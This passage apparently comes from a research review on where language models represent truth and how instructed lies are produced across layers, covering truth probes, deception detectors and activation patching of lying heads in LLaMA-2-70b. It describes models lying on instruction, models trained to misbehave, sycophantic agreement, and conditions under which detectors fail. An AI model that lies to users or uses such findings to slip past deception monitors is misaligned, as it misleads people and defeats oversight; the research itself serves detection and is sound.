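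The theory doesn't explain the most important step in an instructed lie, which is making the false answer more probable than the true one. False attributes in the artificial data are random, so the best response to a false context is to spread probability over all of them. But a model told to lie about whether Paris is in France has only one false answer to give. Predicting the words of consistent liars could teach a model to favor that answer, but neither account specifies at which layer this reversal would happen or whether it would use the truth direction.

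*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that last point. Steering a model along truth directions specific to one domain made it more confident in correct answers, while steering along a general truth direction slightly reduced performance. The successful steering of Llama-3-8B used a direction from a single kind of fact, so it doesn't contradict this result. The paper also found that training after pretraining rearranges how models represent truth, and most experiments on instructed lying use models trained this way.

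## What do the late layers do when no lie is involved?

To judge whether late layers have a special role in lying, we need to know what they do on ordinary text. Some of what they do affects only the form of the output, such as spelling and confidence, but they also seem to help choose answers.

### Turning words back into tokens

A model that has settled on a word of several tokens still has to write it one token at a time. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found neurons that seem to help with this. A neuron is one entry in the lengthened vector inside an MLP block. They studied models built at Anthropic, with up to 64 layers and a modified MLP that makes neurons easier to interpret. One neuron in the last layer is active on the token "st" and makes "rag" more likely to follow, which helps the model write "stragglers" as "st", "rag", "glers". Another is active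 on "n" and makes "app" more likely, which helps with "nappies".

Elhage and colleagues call this re-tokenizing. Early layers often do the reverse. For example, one early neuron is active on "ing" only when it completes "Trending", so it represents the whole word. Neurons in the middle layers tend to represent more abstract things, such as numbers used to count people.

A re-tokenizing neuron acts after the model has chosen a word, which fits the formatting explanation of the late layers. However, it matters little in a true-or-false lie, because "True" and "False" are usually single tokens. It would matter more in a lie that contains an invented name. The evidence is also thin, because Elhage and colleagues judged neurons largely by the passages that activated them most, and they describe the whole layout as "very preliminary".

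### Four stages, and what happens when a layer is missing

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose a more detailed sequence, based on models from five families:

| Stage | Approximate place | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Attention joins neighbouring tokens into words and names |
| Feature engineering | Up to the midpoint | The model builds features such as the meaning of an ambiguous word |
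| Prediction ensembling | From the midpoint | Many components together turn these features into candidate tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Roughly the last tenth | The model removes leftover features and lowers the scores of unlikely tokens |

Most of the late layers therefore belong to the third stage. The evidence for the border between the second and third stages comes partly from a probe that detects whether "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. The probe worked best in the middle layers, where the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions. The meaning was available in those layers, but the model had not yet converted it into a next-token prediction.

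Lad and colleagues also tested how much the models depend on each layer. In four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, they either deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Swapping did less harm than deleting, so neighbouring layers can't depend very strictly on each other's output.

The first layer was an exception in every model, because removing it ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers did about as much damage in some models, although the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. So a model can often work without one of its late layers, but not always without the final one.

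These figures are averages over ordinary text. If a late layer's function were to reverse answers when someone asks for a lie, deleting it would barely change these averages, because such requests are rare. Lad and colleagues add that the stages overlap and that individual tokens may take different paths.

### Raising and lowering the scores of particular tokens

A neuron affects the output by adding a fixed vector w to the residual stream, multiplied by its current activation n. Let u_k be the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token k. Leaving aside the final rescaling of the stream, the neuron changes that token's score by

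Δs_k = n (u_k · w)

A *prediction neuron* has a value of u_k · w that is near zero for most tokens and strongly positive for a few. A *suppression neuron* has strongly negative values for a few tokens. Lad and colleagues found both kinds in 16 models. Prediction neurons begin to appear around the middle of the model and are most common about 85% of the way through. In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumber them.

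Prediction neurons seem to work in groups. In GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues trained probes on 32 of them to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on groups of these neurons were more accurate than probes on single neurons, and sometimes more accurate than the model's own top prediction.

Another experiment ran each layer in a block of five twice. Repeating layers in the second half of a network made its predictions more certain, and repeating those at 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark results. This suggests that these layers mostly raise the probability of an answer that was already likely. If they routinely overturned earlier predictions, a second pass would be less likely to help.

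The equation above is the same for honest answers and lies, and it also applies to attention heads, including late heads that copy false labels from examples in the prompt. This only partly favours the next-token explanation, because Lad and colleagues classified neurons by which tokens they affect, not by when they are active. A neuron that was active only during lies would therefore look like any other prediction neuron.

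### Changing confidence without changing the answer

Some neurons in the final layer have large output vectors that barely affect any token's score directly. This is odd because training usually penalises large weights, so a model should keep them only if they are useful. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these *entropy neurons* work.

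Before the unembedding, the model normalises the residual stream, which roughly means dividing it by its length. The unembedding also almost ignores some directions in the stream. In GPT-2 Small, this is true of about a dozen directions out of 768. A neuron that writes in such a direction makes the stream longer without favouring any token, and the normalisation then shrinks all the scores together. Let z be the rest of the stream and c the amount that the neuron adds, in an ignored direction perpendicular to z. Apart from a constant factor, the score of token k is

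s_k ≈ (u_k · z) / √(‖z‖² + c²)

If z has length 10 and c is 17.3, the denominator rises from 10 to 20 and every score halves.

To see the effect on an answer, suppose that a model is lying about Paris and that its vocabulary has only three tokens. The numbers are invented:

| Change | Scores: "False", "True", "Unsure" | P("False") | P("True") | P("Unsure") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 1, 0 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
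| All scores halved | 2, 0.5, 0 | 73.6% | 16.4% | 10.0% |
| All scores doubled | 8, 2, 0 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 4 points added to "True" | 4, 5, 0 | 26.8% | 72.7% | 0.5% |

Multiplying all the scores by a positive number g gives

P("False") / P("True") = exp(g × (4 − 1))

This is greater than 1 for every positive g, so "False" remains the top answer however much the confidence changes. Changing the top answer requires treating the tokens differently, as in the last row. A change in confidence can still alter some of the answers a user sees, because chat software often draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. In that case, halving the scores would raise the share of truthful replies from about 5% to 16%.

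Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by fixing individual neurons at their average activation and measuring how much the model's prediction error changed, once with the normalisation free to respond and once with its scale held constant. Holding the scale constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly selected neurons, but it removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small. They found entropy neurons in several model families, and in LLaMA-2 7B these neurons changed the model's confidence with little effect on its top token.

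The neurons appear to hedge against confident mistakes. When a passage repeats, GPT-2 Small predicts the next token very confidently. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens and kept one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its usual level. The entropy of the output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, fell by up to 70%. The neuron normally increases the model's loss slightly when the model is right, but limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

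They also found *token frequency neurons*, which move scores in proportion to the logarithm of how common each token is. If f is a token's frequency and c the strength of the push, the lead of "True" over "False" changes by

c × ln(f_True / f_False)

If "True" were twice as common as "False" and c were 1, the change would be 0.69 points, which could decide a near tie but not overcome the 3-point lead in the example.

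Both kinds of neuron complicate experiments on lying. Suppose a model is 99% confident in its honest answers and 80% confident in its lies, and removing a late component closes the gap. The component might only have been making the model less sure of its lies, without helping to choose them.

### How much of their depth do models use?

Csordás and colleagues measured how much whole layers, rather than individual neurons, contribute in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly using ten maths word problems. In the second half of the network, each layer's output was small compared with the residual stream, except in the last few layers. Many layers in the first half partly erased what was already in the stream, while layers after about the middle mostly strengthened it.

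They then skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what the following layers computed and almost none on predictions for later tokens, but it affected the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The logit lens also began to agree with the model's final top five tokens at around the depth where these changes occurred. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token and doesn't compute results for later use.

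That conclusion fits the next-token explanation well. The strengthening is only weak evidence for the formatting explanation, however, because a layer can strengthen the stream overall and still reverse the answer. A reversal needs to change only one direction out of several thousand, the one that separates "True" from "False". Suppose that the stream has length 100 and a component of 3 towards "True". A layer that adds 20 along the rest of the stream and −6 in this direction would reverse the answer, but its output would have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the stream (1 means exactly the same direction), so the measurements could easily miss the reversal.

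Later studies mostly agree that models use their depth unevenly. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) finds the same underuse in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for chat and for long reasoning. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that a model's prediction error falls in inverse proportion to its depth and attributes this to most layers doing similar work.

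Researchers disagree more about whether models use more layers for harder questions. Csordás and colleagues found no increase in the layers used for harder maths problems or for questions that require several facts. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found mixed evidence in pretrained models from five families. The clearest evidence came from models fine-tuned on the test task with few constraints, which reached plausible answers in earlier layers when the task was easier. If models do use more layers for harder questions, results from simple true-or-false lies may not apply to more complicated lies.

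Some measures also make late layers look idle when they are not. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, compare the residual stream at every pair of layers and combine the results into one number:

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)), summed over k from 1 to L − 1

Here L is the number of layers, and ρ(k) is the average similarity between streams that are k layers apart. D equals L if the streams are all unrelated and 1 if they are all the same. In models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, D was only 1.15 to 2.30, as if almost all the layers were redundant.

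But the stream is a running sum, so it resembles its earlier values even if every layer adds something entirely new. Gahtan and colleagues proved that in this case a model with L layers has a D of 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2 and is 1.94 for 32 layers. A low value therefore doesn't show that a model leaves its layers unused. This objection applies to studies that only compare streams, not to experiments that skip layers and measure the damage.

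### What skipping late layers costs

In an early layer-deletion experiment, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that only the first layer was crucial for predicting text. Deleting any other single layer had a barely noticeable effect. Later researchers removed many layers at once. According to a review in *Write Back the Δ* (2026), some models tolerate losing up to half of their deeper layers. Csordás and colleagues note that maths has been the main exception.

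Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, show that the cost also depends on how the experimenter scores the answer. They removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B:

| Task | Model | Cost of removing one late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a plausible continuation of a text | Llama | Negligible, with occasional slight gains |
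| Finding the value stored with a given key | Llama | Close to zero |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, scored by comparing the options' probabilities | Both | Small; most of the damage comes from the earliest layers |
| MMLU, with the model writing out its answer | Both | Substantial |
| GSM8K, maths word problems with written solutions | Qwen | Very large for some layers |

Removing the layers that mattered most lowered Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K by more than 50 percentage points. Layer 35, the last in the model, was among the most important, and removing certain single heads there lowered accuracy by about 60 points. The pattern differs between models, since Llama depended more on its early and middle layers when it reasoned step by step.

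Part of the gap between the two ways of scoring MMLU may come from the length of the replies. Suppose removing a layer spoils 1% of tokens, and one spoiled token ruins a solution. A one-token answer would survive 99% of the time, but a 100-token solution would survive only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

A lower score on written answers can mean that the answer changed or only that its form did. A model loses the point if it calculates the wrong number, starts repeating itself, or never states its result. Comparing the probabilities of fixed options avoids this problem, and on that test removing a single late layer seems to make almost no difference. This is the best evidence here for the formatting explanation of true-or-false lies, which are also a choice between fixed options. The evidence is still indirect, because other layers can compensate for a missing one and the models in these experiments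 weren't asked for false answers.

### Choosing an answer in the second half

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence that the late layers do more than format an answer. The researchers used the tuned lens to follow four older open models through multiple-choice questions. In the first half of the network, the permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D, rose to the top of the token ranking. In the second half, the models settled on one of them. On exam questions, the leading option in Pythia-6.9B kept changing from layer to layer.

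To check this, Gupta and colleagues copied the vector at the answer position from a question about whether a text was positive or negative into a run on an exam question. If they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. If they copied it after the midpoint, the model answered "positive" or "negative". This confirms that the set of possible answers is in place by the midpoint. It doesn't show when the model chooses between them, because they recorded only which set the answer came from. Pythia-6.9B is also weak by current standards, so its late changes of answer may be partly due to missing knowledge.

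*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) provides stronger evidence that late layers add content. It measures how much a model represents about the letters in a word. When the prompt asked about those letters, information about them at the answer position increased again past the model's midpoint, and the increase was much greater in larger models. On questions about a word's last letter, the largest model ended up with more information there than at the word itself, while the smallest had less. Without a question, the signal didn't grow with model size. The later layers of large models therefore seem to work out something the prompt asks for, rather than only adjust a finished answer.

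In *From Parameters to Answers* (2026), erasing the information about continents from the stream damaged answers about which continent a country is in, even at the last layers measured. Like patching the whole stream, this shows only that the answer is present at those layers, not which layers contributed to it, so it doesn't provide further support.

Late layers also appear to drop information that isn't needed to predict the next token. In *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, Lei and Cooper (2025) prompted Llama models about chemical elements. After a prompt such as "The group of Mg is", the next token is the fact itself. After "What is the group of Mg?", it is usually a word like "The". Probes could read the element's group from the middle layers in both cases, but they did much worse in the late layers when the prompt was a question, particularly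 in smaller models. The next-token explanation predicts this difference, while the formatting explanation is compatible with it but doesn't predict it.

*Write Back the Δ* describes a finding that later layers can shift predictions towards generic tokens that alignment training favours, so stopping at an intermediate layer sometimes gives better results.

The late layers may have more left to do when the answer is longer. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to find the layer at which the correct answer to a factual question first ranked highest. For one-token answers, this was on average layer 15 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B (47% of the depth) and layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3-8B (63%). For answers of several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token didn't rank highest until about layer 25 (78%). If lies follow the same pattern, a one-word verdict would usually be available before the late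 layers begin, but the first word of an invented answer would not.

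## Does truth become harder to read near the output?

Once a model has nearly settled on its next token, information about truth has little further effect on the output, so probes might read it less well in the last layers. Researchers test this by training a separate probe at each of several layers and comparing the scores. Scores often fall towards the output, but in recent models the drop is usually small, and it can have several causes.

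### The first curves

Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers at five layers of two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b. They used 6,084 statements on six topics, training each classifier on five topics and testing it on the sixth, so a classifier could score well only if what it learned carried over to a new topic. They also tested the OPT classifiers on 245 sentences that OPT had written and three people had checked against web searches.

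| Layer | Relative depth | OPT, accuracy on the dataset | Llama-2, accuracy on the dataset | OPT, AUROC on its own sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50% | 65.2% | 83.0% | 0.66 |
| 20 | 63% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 0.72 |
| 24 | 75% | 68.9% | 76.2% | 0.74 |
| 28 | 88% | 65.1% | 73.2% | 0.76 |
| 32 | 100% | 64.5% | 71.1% | 0.76 |

Accuracy on the dataset dropped by 6.5 percentage points from the best layer to the last in OPT, and by 12 points in Llama. The earliest layer tested was layer 16, so Llama's accuracy may peak before that.

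These averages combine topics with very different results. From the middle to the last layer of Llama, accuracy fell by 22 points on inventions and 19 on companies, but by only about 1 point on chemical elements, where it had never been high. In OPT, accuracy was higher at the last layer than at the middle one on four of the six topics. We would expect a more uniform pattern if late layers simply discarded information about truth.

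The sentences that OPT wrote are a bigger problem for that idea. The middle layer did worst on them and layer 28 did best. Azaria and Mitchell called the result "somewhat perplexing" and offered no explanation. The sample is small. Layer 28's lead in accuracy amounts to about four sentences over the last layer, though it is about twenty over the middle layer. Most dataset statements follow a fixed pattern, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", while the model's own sentences vary freely. Classifiers trained on late layers may have transferred better from one kind of text to the other, which could explain the result.

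### Newer models lose less

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, provide the most systematic layer-by-layer comparison, covering truth probes at every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used pairs of statements that differ only in the answer. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the false version replaces the answer with "United States Marine Corps", which is true of someone else. This makes it hard for a probe to succeed by recognising words that are typical of false statements.

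The best layer for a single-layer probe was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the model. It beat the last layer by 0.084 AUROC in the smallest model, but by only 0.018 in the largest. Model size mattered more than the choice between these two layers. A probe that reads all layers at once reached an AUROC of 0.82 in the smallest model and 0.944 in the largest.

Other recent curves are even flatter. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) looked for the best direction at several depths in three models. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the AUROC stayed within 0.01 of its maximum from 3/8 of the depth upward in the Llama and Qwen models, and within 0.03 in the Gemma model. The study chose and scored each layer's best direction on the same data, which inflates the scores somewhat, but at every layer.

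Sturgeon and colleagues, who studied role-playing, also ran their truth probes on every layer of three models: Qwen 2.5 14B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. On unseen statements from the same datasets, the probes' AUROC rose to a high level and stayed there through the late layers. It stayed just as steady in models they had trained to misbehave.

A stricter test gave more erratic results. When they left a whole dataset out of training and tested on it, the mean AUROC in Llama 3.3 70B was 0.801 at layer 28, 0.852 at layer 30 and 0.700 at layer 32. These layers, which they call late, are only 35–40% of the way through the 80-layer model, so the swings don't show a decline near the output. But layers only two apart can differ by 0.15 on a test of transfer, which is more than the whole late decline in any of Wu and Wei's models.

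### A peak at two thirds, and a paper that changed its message

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, placed the peak at roughly two thirds of the depth. They took 50 multiple-choice questions, attached each possible answer to its question, and recorded the vector h at the last token. For each question they subtracted the average vector of the wrong answers from the vector of the right one, and then averaged over questions:

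δ = average of [h(question, right answer) − mean of h(question, wrong answers)]

To answer a new question, they chose the option whose vector had the largest component along δ. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the best layers were at 56–70% of the depth. But the search only covered settings from 60% to 90% (60% rounds down to layer 9, or 56%, in a 16-layer model), so it couldn't have found a peak in the first half.

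The curves of two of the models show how rough that range is. These are accuracies on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, mostly with four options, so guessing would give about 25%:

| Depth setting | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 53.0% | 44.2% |
| 70% | 60.6% | 40.2% |
| 75% | 53.0% | 53.2% |
| 80% | 48.6% | 53.2% (same layer as 75%) |
| 90% | 49.0% | 38.4% |

In the Qwen model, accuracy peaks clearly at 70% of the model's depth. Armstrong and colleagues put the Llama model's peak at 56%, because accuracy on a small validation set was highest there, but accuracy on the test questions was 9 points higher at layer 12, which is at 75%.

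The paper has since changed its title and main claim. The first version reported that δ beat the model's answer probabilities by up to 32 points on factual questions, and concluded that models represent more about correctness than they express. It suggested that correctness is easiest to read just before the last layers compress everything into a prediction. The current version, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, covers 12 models. In all 36 comparisons on knowledge questions, δ scored below the best baseline computed from the model's output. The exception is TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The new abstract doesn't mention depth.

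This reversal matters for the late layers because a model computes its output from the vectors of the last layer. If the output separates right from wrong answers at least as well as δ does, the late layers can't have discarded that distinction. They may only have turned it into differences between token scores, which a probe for δ wouldn't measure.

### The curve depends on the statement and the question

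*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compares statements of different difficulty, mainly in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", probes were almost perfect from layer 8. For arithmetic such as 37 + 15 = 52, they became accurate much later. They also needed later layers for counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, and reached an AUROC of only about 0.75. Most of this drop already appeared with lists of three cities. Averaging over easy and hard statements can therefore put the peak at a layer that is not typical of either kind.

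High scores in early layers can also mislead. Between layers 4 and 10, probes still mostly detect whether a sentence is negated. In those layers, a probe trained on affirmative sentences like the one about Paris ranked negated sentences, such as "The city of Boston is not in Australia", almost perfectly backwards, rating false ones as more likely to be true. A curve based only on affirmative sentences would therefore show truth becoming readable at an earlier layer than it does.

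The same paper tested prompts that ask for a judgement, with "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. The question made little difference for simple facts, where probes were almost perfect by the middle layers either way. For sums with one or two operations, the probes' AUROC jumped at a particular layer when the model only read the equation, but rose gradually and peaked only in the final layers when the question was added.

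The next-token explanation gives a simple account of this. After "Answer:", the next token should be the verdict, so the final layers need information about correctness to predict it. After a bare equation, the next token is usually not the verdict. Lei and Cooper's probes for chemical elements depended on the next token in a similar way. But when a model answers honestly, the truth and the prescribed answer coincide, so the probe may only be detecting the word the model is about to write.

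### Detecting deception is a different task

A truth probe is trained to detect whether a statement is true, while a deception detector is trained to detect whether the model's own reply is a lie. The deception detector can also use other clues, such as the instruction or the character the model is playing, so the two curves could peak at different depths even if truth were equally readable at every layer.

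Al Zami and colleagues tested such detectors at 16 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One direction, which they call the extended contrast, scored as follows on average over five datasets:

| Layer | Relative depth | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 0.887 |
| 24 | 30% | 0.865 |
| 28 | 35% | 0.878 |
| 32 | 40% | 0.905 |
| 36 | 45% | 0.927 (highest) |

The knowledge direction, a second component of their detector, depended more on depth. They compared it with 1,000 random directions to test whether it did better than chance. On replies with identical wording, it scored 0.531 at layer 20, where the best random directions scored at least 0.626. At layer 32 it scored 0.783, above the corresponding threshold of 0.702.

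The benchmark's probe ranked lies in which the model denied knowing something almost backwards at layer 20, but reached an AUROC of 0.967 on them at layer 36. This improvement shows that a quarter of the way through the network can be too early for a detector, but both layers are in the first half, so it gives little evidence about the last third.

The results also show the risk of choosing the best layer from a single run. Another of their detectors had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on lies and on honest replies) of 0.745 at layer 36, 0.910 at layer 40 and 0.757 at layer 44. Al Zami and colleagues treat the layer 40 value as a spike. Someone who relied on layer 40 alone would have concluded that deception is easiest to detect at exactly half the depth.

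A third quantity is whether the model's answer will be correct. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict this after the model had read a question but before it began to answer. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes stopped improving in the intermediate layers. Such a probe may detect that a question is unfamiliar without detecting whether any particular statement is true.

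### Three causes of a decline

Suppose that a truth probe does worse in a late layer than in a middle one. The information may be gone, it may have moved to another direction, or the probe may transfer less well to new topics. A simple model shows how to tell these apart. Let Δ be the distance between the average scores that a probe gives to true and false statements, and let σ be the spread of the scores within each group. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves, then

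AUROC = Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With Δ = 3 and σ = 1, the AUROC is 0.983.

When the AUROC falls in late layers, those layers may have cancelled the truth signal, or other signals may have made it harder to detect, so the decline alone doesn't show that the information is gone. If Δ stays at 3 while the spread σ doubles from 1 to 2, the AUROC falls from 0.983 to 0.856 even though no layer has removed any of the truth signal. Smaller changes are enough to produce the declines that Wu and Wei measured. If the ratio of Δ to σ fell from 3 to about 2.6, the AUROC would drop by 0.018, the decline they found in their largest model.

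**The information has moved to a different direction.** If the truth direction turns by an angle θ between two layers, a probe from the earlier layer has a separation of only Δ cos θ in the later one. A new probe trained at the later layer recovers the full separation. Sturgeon and colleagues found a similar change between two versions of Llama 3.3 70B, before and after training that made it misbehave. At layer 56, a new truth probe for the retrained version had a cosine of only about 0.58 with the original probe, yet both versions showed the same high plateau.

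**The probe transfers worse.** Suppose that true and false statements differ by c along a direction shared by all topics and by s along a perpendicular direction specific to each topic. A probe trained on one topic learns the combination of the two. Its separations are then

same topic: √(c² + s²)

another topic: c² / √(c² + s²)

With c = 3 and s = 0, the separation is 3 on both the same topic and another topic. If a later layer splits the same difference equally between the two parts (c = s ≈ 2.12), the separation stays 3 on the same topic but falls to 1.5 on another.

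The AUROCs for these invented cases are:

| Change in the late layer | Probe from the middle layer | New probe, same topic | New probe, another topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| The spread doubles | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| The truth direction turns (cosine 0.58) | 0.891 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Half the difference becomes specific to the topic | 0.933 | 0.983 | 0.856 |

Most published curves come from training a new probe at each layer, so a simple rotation of the truth direction between layers can't explain their decline. There is also little evidence that the direction keeps rotating in the late layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes for simple facts changed direction sharply around the middle of the network, but those from late layers pointed in similar directions.

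Azaria and Mitchell's declines could come from worse transfer, because they always tested on a topic that the classifier hadn't seen. At layer 20 of OPT, their classifiers averaged 86.4% on the statements they had trained on and 71.0% on the held-out topic. Overfitting explains some of that gap, since the classifiers still got 62.5% of their training statements right when the labels were randomly shuffled. Armstrong and colleagues give another reason to expect poor transfer. In most of their models, the directions for science questions and for common misconceptions were nearly perpendicular, so a probe for one worked poorly on the other.

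Transfer doesn't always get worse with depth, though. Sturgeon and colleagues trained probes on plain text and tested them on the same kind of statement in chat format. In Llama 3.3 70B, these probes were at chance at layers 24 to 30, but their AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 (70% of the depth). A researcher who used only this test would conclude that truth becomes easier to read towards the output. OPT's improvement on its own sentences could have a similar cause.

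Wu and Wei's decline is better evidence of a real loss, because their training and test statements come from the same 37 relations, such as birthplaces and political parties. Even here, a linear probe could miss information that a layer stores in a nonlinear form. A shortage of training examples could have the same effect. For the probe that reads all layers, Wu and Wei estimate that the share of the possible improvement still missing after D labels is

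B / (B + D√N)

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters and B is about 3,400 for truth in Qwen2.5. With 5,000 labels, roughly the number Azaria and Mitchell used, about half the improvement would still be missing in the 0.5-billion model but only 7% in the 72-billion one. If late layers need more labels than middle layers, too small a training set would make truth seem to fade, especially in small models.

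Probes can fail more badly when the model is answering falsely. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a probe fitted in one role ranked false statements above true ones in late layers when the role changed, while a probe fitted on both roles still ranked them correctly.

### Why a modest decline fits every explanation

The deceptive-output explanation can't fully explain the decline in Wu and Wei's results. Under it, truth could be easy to read at 67% of the depth, where the late layers still use it, and harder to read at the end. Wu and Wei's best layers, at 64–80%, fit this well, but their models weren't lying, so the late layers weren't replacing true answers with false ones. Something else, such as ordinary preparation for output, must also weaken the signal.

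If the late layers are predicting the next token, how easily truth can be read near the output depends on what comes next. After a bare statement, the next token may be a full stop or the start of another sentence, and truth has only a small influence on it. We would expect truth to become modestly harder to read, or to stay equally readable if nothing overwrites the signal.

The formatting explanation is compatible with truth becoming harder to read near the output or staying just as readable. The late layers may leave the earlier truth signal in the residual stream, where a probe can still detect it, or they may obscure it with information about spelling and confidence.

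A more extreme result could separate the two explanations. If truth were already unreadable where the late layers begin, even to a well-trained probe on familiar topics, the deceptive-output explanation would be hard to defend, because those layers would have no truth to replace. The recent curves rule this out for simple facts in the models tested, since truth is at or near its most readable at that depth. This removes one objection to a late reversal but doesn't show that one happens. To find out whether it does, researchers have to follow the answer through the layers of models that are actually lying.

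## Where in the network is a true-or-false answer reversed?

When a model follows an instruction to lie about Paris, one or more of its layers must make "False" the more probable answer. In comparisons of honest and lying runs, this reversal mostly appears between about 25% and 60% of the way through the network for one-word lies, before the late layers.

### Comparing truth directions

One way to follow the reversal uses average activations. At each layer, researchers subtract the average vector for false statements from the average vector for true ones, once for the honest runs and once for the lying runs. This gives two truth directions, d_honest and d_lying, and their cosine similarity is

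cos = (d_honest · d_lying) / (‖d_honest‖ ‖d_lying‖)

A cosine of 1 means that the layer separates true from false statements in the same way under both instructions. A cosine of 0 means that the two directions are perpendicular, and −1 means that they are opposite, so the direction from false to true statements in a lying run matches the direction from true to false statements in an honest run.

Researchers often describe a fall from 1 towards −1 as a rotation, but no signal inside the model has to rotate. Take again a layer that holds the truth with strength α and the prescribed answer with strength β, along perpendicular directions u and v. Its honest direction is proportional to αu + βv and its lying direction to αu − βv, which gives

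cos = (α² − β²) / (α² + β²)

| Strength of truth (α) | Strength of prescribed answer (β) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.8 |

In this example, the cosine falls because the answer signal grows, while the truth signal stays just as strong. A negative cosine is therefore evidence only that the model has combined the truth with the instruction by that layer.

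### The reversal in a 70-billion-parameter model

Campbell and colleagues trained truth probes on the output of each of the 5,120 attention heads in LLaMA-2-70b-chat, which has 80 layers. They used scientific facts and read the outputs at the answer position, training one set of probes with the model instructed to be honest and another with it instructed to lie. In the early and middle layers, a fair number of probes trained under one instruction also worked under the other, with accuracies of up to 90%. After about layer 23 (29% of the depth), many probes scored far below chance under the other instruction, some as low as 10%. The weights of the honest and lying probes also pointed in nearly opposite directions from about this layer on.

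They then tested which layers affect the answer by patching, which here means copying the outputs of attention heads from honest runs into lying runs. They patched five neighbouring layers at a time, at the last 25 tokens of the prompt. Patching layers 19–23 (24–29% of the way through the network) had the largest effect, raising the lying model's accuracy on scientific facts from 2% to 63%.

Those five layers contain 320 heads. To find out which ones mattered, Campbell and colleagues patched all but one of them, leaving out a different head each time, and checked whether accuracy dropped on 50 of the facts. Accuracy dropped for only 46 of the omitted heads, or 0.9% of all the heads in the model. Patching just these 46 raised accuracy on the full set of facts to 83%, compared with 64% for all 320. One possible reason is that patching some of the other heads makes the honest answer less likely.

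The 46 heads worked less well on other topics:

| Topic | Honest run | Lying run | Lying run with 46 heads patched | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% | 86% |
| Cities | 83.9% | 4.5% | 68.8% | 81% |
| Companies | 98.4% | 3.1% | 72.1% | 72% |
| Animals | 89.9% | 5.1% | 63.5% | 69% |
| Chemical elements | 64.8% | 15.1% | 46.0% | 62% |
| Inventions | 81.1% | 19.7% | 40.2% | 33% |

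The figure for chemical elements is low partly because the model's knowledge of them is weak. On inventions, the patch closed only a third of the gap. An accuracy near 50% is also hard to interpret, because the patch may have disrupted the lie without restoring the honest answer.

The wording of the instruction made at least as much difference as the topic. When the prompt asked for answers "in a lying manner" and the reply had a different opening, copying the same 46 heads from honest runs into lying ones raised accuracy to 89–99% on all six topics, which is too high for disruption to explain. When the prompt asked for answers "in an inaccurate manner", again with another opening, accuracy reached only 28–53%. Copying the heads from lying runs into honest ones lowered accuracy on scientific facts from 96% to 20% with the original lying prompt, but only to 71% with a prompt asking for "deceptive"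 answers. The 46 heads are clearly important, but they aren't the whole mechanism for every lying prompt.

A small set of heads can also be enough to change an answer without being necessary for it. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* found that, in models with about 70 billion parameters, patching a small set of heads could restore the original behaviour, but replacing those heads' outputs with averages did not reliably remove it. The paper attributes this to redundancy, meaning that other heads can perform the same function.

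### Which tokens the patch has to cover

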